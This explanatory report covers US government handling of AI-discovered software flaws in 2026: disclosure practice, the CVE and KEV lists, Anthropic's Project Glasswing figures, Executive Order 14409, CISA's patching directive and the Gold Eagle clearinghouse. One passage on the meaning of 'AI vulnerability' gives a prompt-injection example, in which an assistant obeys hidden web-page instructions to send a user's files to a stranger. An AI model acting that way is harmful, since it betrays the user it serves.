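# US government clearinghouses for AI-related software flaws and federal testing agreements with frontier AI developers

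## How software flaws are reported and which agencies are involved

In 2026 the United States government set up two voluntary arrangements to address AI's effect on computer security. One is Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that takes in reports of software flaws found with AI, checks them and passes them to those who can act on them. The other is a set of agreements under which companies that build the most capable AI models let government evaluators test the models before release. Gold Eagle adds to a much older routine for handling flaws, which researchers, software companies and a few public bodies developed over several decades, mostly without any law requiring it.

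### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or their settings that lets someone do what the system's owner never meant to allow. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines it slightly more broadly, as any condition or behaviour that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". (CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and software makers deal with each other.) Because the policy can be implicit, a photo viewer that runs a stranger's commands has a vulnerability even if no written rule forbids it.

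An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Many bugs don't affect security, and people who receive reports spend much of their day separating those bugs from vulnerabilities.

Publishing a software flaw helps both the people who have to fix it and the people who want to exploit it. Keeping the flaw secret is no better, because customers continue running software they would otherwise have switched off or shielded. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes.

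### One flaw from discovery to repair

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a free library for reading image files, which hundreds of products include. The library mishandles a malformed picture, so anyone who gets a victim to open such a picture can run commands on the victim's machine. This hypothetical example follows the usual route.

After finding the flaw, the researcher reports it privately to the library's maintainer and attaches a proof of concept, in this case a picture that makes the library malfunction. CERT/CC calls the recipient the "vendor", whether it is a company selling a product or a volunteer maintaining free code. If the researcher cannot find the vendor, or the vendor never answers, a coordinator can take the report instead.

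The maintainer must then validate the report by reproducing the problem and deciding whether it affects security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal civilian cyber-defence agency, also accepts reports, and according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* its analysts compare each new one with those on file to catch duplicates. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026), which runs the public catalogue of flaws, held a forum on AI-enabled discovery, and the organisers concluded from participants' answers that triage had become the main bottleneck. Speakers described reports that contained fabricated evidence or referred to files and functions that do not exist. The facilitators treated their polling as a beta test, and about half of those who answered handle incoming reports themselves, so the results reflect that group's workload more than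 conditions across the industry.

Once a flaw is confirmed, somebody has to work out which products contain it, because fixing a software library doesn't fix the phones, printers and hospital scanners that shipped with an old copy. At the same forum, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said this is hard because components are listed under inconsistent names and with incomplete identifiers, so matching a flawed component to finished products takes manual work and produces false alarms.

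Meanwhile, everyone who knows about the flaw observes an embargo, an agreement to say nothing about it until a set date. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with every added party and every added week, and that others can find the same flaw independently. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is a strong reason to publish sooner. If a vendor does not respond or will not commit to a reasonable schedule, CISA may disclose the flaw as early as 45 days after its first attempt at contact, whether or not a patch exists.

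The maintainer writes the patch, and the researcher often checks that it works. Makers of the affected products then build the corrected library into their own software, test it and prepare updates, which can take far longer than writing the patch. The parties publish details of the flaw together on the agreed date, under a public identifier that everyone can use to refer to it.

The last step, installing the patch, lies mostly outside the process, and CERT/CC treats it as a separate discipline called vulnerability management. This stage is also dangerous because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and see exactly what the patch repaired.

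### When many vendors share the flawed code

A researcher with one flaw and one vendor can manage by email. With the image library, twenty product makers are involved besides the researcher, so 210 pairs of parties might need to talk. If each party talks to a coordinator instead, there are only 21 connections. This is the basic case for using a coordinator. CERT/CC also recommends one where the reporter lacks experience, where the reporter and vendor are in dispute, or where a flaw could affect major infrastructure.

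CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* dates the group's own coordination work to its founding in 1988. The user instructions that CERT/CC wrote for VINCE, its platform for running cases, give a good idea of how the work goes. A reporter fills in a form and receives a tracking number. The coordinators put any questions to the reporter before they accept the case, and then add the vendors they think are affected. A vendor who hears about the case some other way can ask to join. All of them share one discussion, where they can post messages and files, and each vendor can supply a statement for publication. Before anything goes out, the coordinators typically circulate a draft of the public note so that the participants can correct it. (CISA replaced VINCE in September 2026 with a system that it hosts itself, as French (2026), in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability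 disclosure*, reported.)

Embargoes remain a problem even with a coordinator. If twenty vendors are in one discussion, any of them can leak the secret, and the slowest still delays the rest.

### CVE, the National Vulnerability Database and the exploited-flaws list

Three public lists do different jobs here, and people confuse them constantly.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list identifies software flaws by number. The CVE Program's *About CVE* describes it as a catalogue with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability. The nonprofit MITRE runs the programme under a contract with CISA, but other organisations, each authorised to cover its own area, issue most of the numbers. These are typically vendors of the affected products or security research firms. NIST notes that neither MITRE nor these organisations help to fix the flaws on the list.

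The number of CVE records is a poor measure of danger because a CVE number doesn't indicate how dangerous a flaw is. The programme published about 109,000 records in 2026 up to 5 December, more than twice the roughly 48,000 in all of 2025, according to monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*. Some such growth reflects only changes in how numbers are assigned. For example, after the Linux project gained the right to issue CVE numbers in February 2024, it began assigning them to thousands of routine bug fixes.

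The programme's contract nearly ended in 2025 before a last-minute extension, as Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*. Budget cuts at CISA have also led some experts to ask whether another organisation should take over. In September 2026 CISA published a plan to improve the quality of the records. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, told Starks that he supported everything in the plan, but complained that it does nothing about the large and growing share of new records that lack a machine-readable identifier for the affected software. The lack of these identifiers also makes it hard to trace the image library into finished products.

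The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database. The database supplements CVE records with information defenders need to use them, such as lists of affected products and severity scores from 0 to 10. NIST previously aimed to analyse every record. Since 15 April 2026, it has analysed only those that meet certain criteria and added the rest with the label "lowest priority". According to SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software*, the two main groups NIST still analyses in full are flaws that attackers have already exploited and flaws in critical software.

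NIST analysed nearly 42,000 flaw records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that had been building since early 2024 (NIST, 2026). Users can email NIST to request analysis of a particular flaw. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that issued the flaw's ID number has already provided one. That organisation is typically the vendor, so many companies now score the severity of their own flaws without a separate score from NIST.

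CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is by far the shortest of the three. It lists flaws that attackers have actually used, and it has legal force within the federal government. A directive that CISA (2026) issued on 10 June requires federal agencies to prioritise patches by four factors: whether the affected machine faces the public internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives them. Agencies have three days to patch flaws with the most dangerous combinations of these factors, and must also look for signs that an intruder got in before the patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. Low-risk flaws can wait, in some cases until a system's next major upgrade.

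Private companies don't have to follow the catalogue. Tenable cites a finding from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Tenable sells software for managing flaws, so it has an interest in that figure. But KEV flaws are the ones with the most widely publicised need for patching, and if the figure is even roughly right, finding more flaws faster won't help much unless organisations install the fixes.

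### Two meanings of "AI vulnerability"

The phrase "AI vulnerability" can mean two different things. An AI-discovered flaw is a weakness in ordinary software that someone found with the help of an AI model. If a model had spotted the bug in the image library, the bug, its patch and its CVE number would have been the same. An AI-system flaw is a weakness in an AI model or in a product built on one, even if a person found it without using AI. For example, an assistant has such a flaw if it reads a web page and follows instructions hidden in the text to send its user's files to a stranger.

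Press wording makes it easy to confuse flaws found by AI with flaws in AI systems. The title of Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, is accurate, but a newcomer could easily take it to mean a place for reporting faults in chatbots. Gold Eagle handles flaws discovered by AI. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, more clearly calls its subject "AI-derived" vulnerability information, and reports that the presidential order behind the clearinghouse concerns finding and repairing software vulnerabilities. The summary of the July forum on CVE also separated the categories, listing attacks through prompts and data leaks from AI tools under a heading for risks that come from adopting AI.

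The distinction between ordinary software flaws and AI-system flaws is sometimes unclear. A chatbot runs on web servers and databases, and a vulnerability in those is an ordinary software flaw even though it is in an AI company's product. When one AI model discovers that another can be persuaded to ignore its safeguards, the weakness is in the second model, so it counts as an AI-system flaw regardless of how capable the first model is.

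### What each agency normally does

CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. It helps civilian agencies and private infrastructure operators defend their networks, coordinates the disclosure of flaws, and can issue binding security orders to civilian agencies.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency within the Department of War. Its stated mission is to collect foreign signals intelligence and protect National Security Systems, the networks that carry classified or military information (NSA, 2026).

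The Treasury manages the government's money and is the main federal contact for banks on cybersecurity. It has no long history of handling software flaws, but the June 2026 order put its secretary in charge of forming the clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director and the heads of the departments that contain NSA and CISA. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, advises the president on cyber policy and tries to coordinate the agencies' work.

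NIST runs the vulnerability database and develops measurements and technical standards, most of them voluntary for private companies. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, evaluates AI models and represents the government in the testing agreements with AI developers.

### The disclosure guidance of July 2026

On 15 July 2026, a day after the White House announced Gold Eagle, CISA and NSA published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* with the British and Dutch national cybersecurity centres and Japan's coordination centre. The twelve-page guide is for software manufacturers and online service providers, and is voluntary for most American companies. An earlier directive already required federal civilian agencies to publish a disclosure policy, and the European Union's Cyber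 Resilience Act requires suppliers operating in the EU to have one.

The guide mainly recommends that companies publish such a policy and open it to everyone, whatever their nationality or age. The policy should tell researchers where to send a report, what to include, and which tests are off limits, such as planting malware or deleting data. Within those limits, the agencies want the scope to be wide, because restricting research to certain network addresses does not stop attackers from targeting others. They also want companies to promise "safe harbor", meaning they would treat good-faith research under the policy as authorised and not sue over it. Researchers have faced legal threats for this sort of work, and the guide includes sample wording that a company's lawyers can adapt.

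The agencies suggest that companies reply to reports within a fixed period, such as two to three business days, through a channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook a report or accidentally disclose it. Developers should look for other flaws of the same type while fixing the first. Companies should request CVE numbers even for flaws their own staff found, and should not fix flaws silently or bind researchers with non-disclosure agreements, because customers are less likely to install an update if they don't know what it fixes. The guide recommends time limits on embargoes but does not specify a number of days. A company that lacks the staff for this work can have a coordinator such as CISA do much of it.

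Most of the guide's advice is long-standing good practice. The guide does not mention AI. The closest it comes is a remark that a sound programme helps an organisation adjust to changes in the "frequency and quality" of the reports it receives. Two weeks later, some participants at the CVE forum described report volumes ten times their previous level. Volunteers who maintain free code like the image library have the least capacity to handle that increase. CISA and its partners address them only in a footnote, which recognises that expectations for disclosure policies vary for open-source maintainers.

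## The surge in AI-discovered flaws and the executive order of June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. The company had found that the model could discover software flaws and write exploits for them better than all but the most skilled people. Because Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, it gave the model first to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair it before attackers had a similar model. Eight weeks after the announcement, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that takes much the same approach.

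### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The $4 million looks small, given that volunteers would have to write many of the patches.

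By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a free library that many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched these OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws by the time of the announcement.

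On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic extended the restricted release to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it moved the participants into a broader programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

### How many flaws people have confirmed and patched

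The first results came on 22 May, in an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, most of them in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 400 of these and 1,600 less severe bugs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not report how many of the ten thousand flaws the partners had patched in total, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the partners' products became.

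The record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (roughly nine in ten) were real and 1,094 (roughly six in ten) were as serious as the model had estimated.

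Far fewer flaws had reached the people who could fix them. Coopersmith (2026) relayed Anthropic's count of reports and patches to a mailing list on open-source security the day after the count appeared, in a post titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) has since updated the count, most recently on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
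|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled between the two dates, from 6% to 12%. But as far as Anthropic could tell, the number of flaws that maintainers knew about and had not patched tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

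According to the November figures, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 94% of them real, but that share includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Of the 5,087 reports sent to maintainers, 3,225 had no outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. These may include false alarms, so the 5,087 reports are not all confirmed flaws.

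Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that its disclosure policy allows for a fix, some maintainers had probably patched flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some of them had asked the company to slow down. The 90-day window explained much of the low number for the reports counted in May, but by November those reports were long past it.

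The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about data in which almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. About five months into Project Glasswing, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the company's public ledger of findings and found 202 patched flaws, while the dashboard counted 421. For 18 of the findings, a patch existed before Anthropic sent its report.

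Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check these discrepancies against the ledger. The most important discrepancy is in the severity ratings. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two grades, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. If a model overrates flaws to that degree, someone has to re-sort its reports before a maintainer can tell which flaws to fix first.

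### How far Mythos Preview went beyond earlier models

A model that finds many new flaws is not necessarily much better than its predecessors. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a weakness from developing an exploit for a known one. An attacker needs both skills, and announcements tend to conflate them.

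To assess exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index, plotted models on it by date, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were level. Epoch's explanation is that several of the published comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the Glasswing partners received a stronger version.

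*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, supports the same conclusion. The institute found the largest improvement on simulated attacks that require many steps in sequence. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks from start to finish, though it completed the harder one in only three of ten attempts.

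The evidence on finding flaws is weaker, because no public test of that skill was still hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch instead counted serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations. The number exceeded its 2025 level by 142% in April and by 262% in May. The increase looks like an effect of better models, but Glasswing also provided up to $100 million of free computing for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The security start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code, so this result only partly supports the objection that less capable models could have found the same flaws.

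The developers of curl, a free tool for transferring data, had already checked its code with several AI scanners when Mythos Preview reported five problems. One was a genuine vulnerability, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Garrity's later comparison with maintainers' ratings casts some doubt on the claim about severity, although earlier models may have judged it even less accurately.

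The doubt about discovery matters less for policy than it might seem. If older and cheaper models can also find most of these flaws, restricting one model does little to stop attackers from finding them, which strengthens the case for repairing software quickly.

### How soon attackers exploit published flaws

Warnings about AI usually assume that attackers now need less time to turn a published flaw into an attack. The best recent figures are in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), which covers 495 flaws whose exploitation VulnCheck confirmed in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's own list of exploited flaws is longer than CISA's. The median time from a flaw's publication in the CVE catalogue to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

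Other figures in the same report are less alarming. Attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, compared with 29% in 2025. They exploited about 200 newly published flaws within 31 days, almost the same number as in the two previous years. The number of published flaws rose by 45% in six months, but the number of exploited flaws rose by only 10%. The figures for 2026 will rise, however, because evidence of an attack often surfaces months later.

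AI-discovered flaws do not appear to be more dangerous than others. Garrity traced 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Anthropic had found only one of the 14, a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost. It is unclear from these data what would happen if models like Mythos Preview became cheap and common, because few people had access to one for nearly all of the period covered.

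According to Tenable, Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that exploited flaws had become the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31% of breaches. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) gives the same study's median time to fix a flaw fully as 43 days, 11 days longer than a year earlier. The median attack comes later, at 80 days, but nearly a quarter of exploited flaws are already under attack by the day they are published, and no patching schedule can prevent those attacks.

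### What Executive Order 14409 tells agencies to do

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new avenue of attack. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is three pages long and names no company or model.

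Section 2 covers defence, and most of its measures were due within 30 days, by 2 July. It begins with the government's own networks, as does the fact sheet released with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Military and classified systems have their own paragraphs. Section 2(c) requires the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to issue binding directives and other guidance to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems and expand federal programmes that improve AI-enabled defensive tools.

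Under Section 2(c), CISA is also to help others, such as state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain such tools, including, "where appropriate", the most capable AI models. This goes further than Glasswing did at first, when access went mainly to large companies and maintainers of important code. However, the order does not specify who would pay for a small hospital's access or who would install the patches there.

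The clearinghouse comes from section 2(d), which puts the Treasury in charge. The section lists three groups of tasks for the new body:

- to coordinate and "deconflict" scanning for flaws, which in practice means keeping several parties from searching the same code without knowing of each other;
- to discover flaws and validate them;
- to coordinate repairs, decide which come first, and help distribute patches.

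Companies take part voluntarily. The paragraph refers to software vulnerabilities in general, so it also covers flaws that people find without AI. It does not specify whether the government must keep a report confidential or whether agencies may use a reported flaw for their own purposes. The White House announced the result, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline.

Section 3 covers the models themselves and gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to complete the work jointly. Section 3(a) requires them to develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of NSA decides which models exceed that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. The test measures only cyber capability, so it would not cover a model whose only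 danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

Because the process is classified, developers cannot check their own models against the threshold. Section 3(b) therefore calls for a voluntary framework in which they can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", the organisations that get it early to find and fix flaws. The developer and the government would choose those partners together, whereas Anthropic chose its own launch partners in April.

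The 30 days run up to the date when trusted partners receive the model, not the date of its public release. Suppose a developer plans to give its model to a group of banks and software companies on 1 October and to everyone on 1 December. The government's access could then begin on 1 September at the earliest. The order doesn't set how long the developer must wait between the partner release and the public one. It also sets no minimum for the government's access, so a company could offer a week and still fit the order's description.

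The administration had shelved an earlier draft in May that would have given the government up to 90 days with a model and left out the Commerce Secretary. Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so a 90-day wait would have used up between a quarter and a half of its head start, compared with a sixth at most for a 30-day wait.

The signed version gives Commerce only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. It does not mention CAISI by name. NIST had been testing models for developers since before the order, but under the order it advises on a process that NSA, an intelligence agency, controls.

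### What the order can require of a private company

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Agencies must follow it where it is lawful, but it can create duties for private companies only if it has a basis in the Constitution or an act of Congress. The Supreme Court set this limit in 1952, in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer, when it ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by executive order without such a basis.

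A president can require more of companies when a suitable statute authorizes it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to require developers of the most powerful models to report the results of safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Order 14409 invokes no such statute against developers. Under it, they "would be able to" consult the government and provide access. A company that declines does not violate the order and faces no penalty under it.

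Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. An agency therefore cannot cite section 3 to turn the voluntary framework into a licensing requirement. But the clause governs only how section 3 is read. Agencies keep their powers under other laws, which is relevant to the suspension of two Anthropic models later the same month.

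Refusing may still put a developer at a disadvantage. The government buys AI services and decides who may handle classified work, so a developer that wants government contracts or classified work has a reason to cooperate. Outsiders would find it hard to measure how strong this pressure is, since neither side has much interest in describing it.

The order gives limited protection to developers who cooperate. Section 3(b) makes access subject to "appropriate" safeguards for confidentiality and intellectual property, but doesn't list them. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company whose model leaked from a federal laboratory would have to rely on a separate contract or another law to sue. Section 5 also makes all work under the order depend on available funds, which only Congress can appropriate.

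Section 4, the provision that affects private persons most directly, instructs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It directs prosecutors to existing statutes, including those on computer fraud and wire fraud, and creates no new crime.

### CISA's directive on patching

Federal agencies, unlike companies, soon faced a binding requirement. On 10 June, eight days after the order, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which it described as reflecting the order's priorities, according to CyberScoop. CISA had probably started writing the directive before the order, since eight days is very little time to write one.

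CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) states that federal law authorises the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue such directives and requires civilian agencies to comply with them. The directives do not apply to national security systems or to certain systems of the military and the intelligence agencies.

Under the previous rule, agencies generally had two weeks to fix any newer flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, whatever machine it was on. The new deadlines depend on the four questions about exposure, catalogue status, automation and control. InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* reproduces all sixteen combinations of answers, which fit into a smaller table. "Upgrade" here means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, as CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines it.

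| Machine and exploit | In catalogue, partial control | In catalogue, total control | Not in catalogue, partial control | Not in catalogue, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, automatable | 3 days | 3 days + triage | 14 days | 3 days |
| Exposed, not automatable | 14 days | 3 days + triage | 60 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, automatable | 14 days | 3 days + triage | 60 days | 60 days |
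| Neither | 14 days | 14 days | Upgrade | Upgrade |

The top right cell matters most for AI-discovered flaws. An agency must fix such a flaw within three days, even if no one has seen an attacker use it, when the machine is exposed and an automated attack would take it over completely. The old catalogue rule would not have covered this flaw. By contrast, a flaw that gives total control of an internal machine can wait for the next upgrade if no one is exploiting it and attackers cannot automate the exploit.

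Taking a machine off the public internet can extend the deadline for fixing a flaw, and adding the flaw to the catalogue can shorten it immediately. CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions for every numbered flaw, but each agency has to work out which of its machines are exposed. Tenable reports that when CISA tried the scheme at one large civilian agency, about 1% of the flaws on the agency's machines fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait for an upgrade. Other agencies may have more machines exposed.

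"Triage" in the table means a forensic check of whether an intruder got in before the patch. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes CISA's recommended schedule, which starts when a flaw enters the catalogue. Within two hours, an agency should work out whether it is affected and call in its response team. During the first day, staff should copy the machines' memory before installing the patch, because switching a computer off destroys that evidence. They should write a report by the end of the third day.

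Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the full set of deadlines. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worried that people would treat them as a standard for every organisation. CISA has since imposed a similarly short deadline at least once. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* on an order to address flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large part of the web. It was still unclear at the time how many attacks had succeeded.

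The directive does not apply to private companies directly, but it affects some through contracts. CISA told agencies to review their agreements with contractors who run federal systems. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, made its own matching rules mandatory by the same date in December. Cloud companies therefore have to follow those rules only if they want federal customers.

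Wiley also noted that the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch. An agency running open-source software with one of the roughly 4,460 reported but unpatched flaws on Anthropic's list has nothing to install, however short its deadline. The clearinghouse's duties under section 2(d) include getting patches written for such flaws.

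## Gold Eagle: how the federal clearinghouse handles a reported flaw

The official documents on Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the June order required the Treasury to form, are short. Much of the press coverage relies on a call with journalists on 14 July 2026, launch day. Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, spoke on the record, and a senior White House official spoke anonymously. The anonymous official made some of the more ambitious claims, including that a joint team of engineers fixes flaws.

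### Who runs it and who takes part

The White House (2026) presented Gold Eagle as a joint effort of the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War with open-source groups and infrastructure companies. It relies on "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", which suggests that the agencies got no new money for it. The Treasury manages the clearinghouse, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, and CISA has since stated that it helps run it. The announcement does not mention NSA, but the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, lists NSA's director among the officials who make up the clearinghouse under the order. The public still doesn't know what part NSA plays, if any.

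Cairncross, who did most of the public explaining, is leaving. *Scoop* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) broke the news on 19 November. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting White House cyber director (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). CISA had no permanent head either (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*), so two of the offices behind Gold Eagle were under temporary leadership.

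The White House has described Gold Eagle more broadly than CISA has. In July the White House called it a new model of cyber defence in which government and industry find, rank and patch flaws together. A month later, a CISA fact sheet quoted by the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive described it as "a software capability" for taking in, validating and deduplicating reports. CISA may have been describing the part it knows best. Still, the best-documented part of Gold Eagle is a sorting tool attached to CISA's existing disclosure programme.

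The White House declined to name the participating companies, according to CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). WaterISAC, which American water utilities use to share security information, announced two days after the launch that it was taking part and would pass useful findings to its members. Members that want to join directly can apply through a government email address, according to WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026).

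At launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking flaws, but it did not say how many. By early December 2026, the government did not appear to have published any count of reports, participants or patches. Anthropic's dashboard has problems, but it shows outsiders how many reports the company sent and how many led to a patch.

Katie Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling flaws and runs the consultancy Luta Security. At the start of the programme, in the firm's *Gold Eagle*, she urged the government to measure how many flaws get fixed, how long the fixes take and how often the same bugs return, both before and after the launch. If the agencies took these measurements before July, they could still publish them. Otherwise, it will be hard to separate Gold Eagle's effect from everything else that changed in 2026.

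### VINCE, "VINTS" and VINCE-NT

The platform behind Gold Eagle is probably VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, which CERT/CC uses to run its cases. Both CyberScoop and The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* gave that full name but called the platform "VINTS". The reporters probably heard the right name on the July call and misspelled it, since "Vince" and "vints" sound the same in most American accents.

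VINTS is almost certainly VINCE. It could also be a garbled form of VINCE-NT, CISA's newer platform, which would fit CyberScoop's description of a "new platform". But officials said in July that the clearinghouse was already taking in reports, two months before VINCE-NT opened. They also credited the platform to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), the home of CERT/CC, whereas CISA hosts VINCE-NT itself. In August, Paul Ruggiero of SEI told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE "will ingest AI-scale vulnerability reporting" and then use automation and AI to rank the reports for CERT/CC.

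Gold Eagle supplies cases to VINCE, where coordinators, finders and vendors discuss them. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reported from the fact sheet that Gold Eagle does the initial sorting, and that cases are then opened in VINCE for reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure. CISA called Gold Eagle an "additional source of vulnerability reporting at scale" in a statement quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Ruggiero's account places the sorting inside VINCE, while CISA's places it in a separate tool that feeds VINCE, but a company reporting a flaw would notice little difference.

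A notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* gives 17 September 2026 as the launch date of VINCE-NT, the portal where CISA manages all its disclosure cases. After 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report must submit it there. VINCE-NT replaces the older VINCE only for CISA's cases, and VINCE remains open for people who want to reach CERT/CC. The United States therefore now has two federally sponsored portals with nearly identical names.

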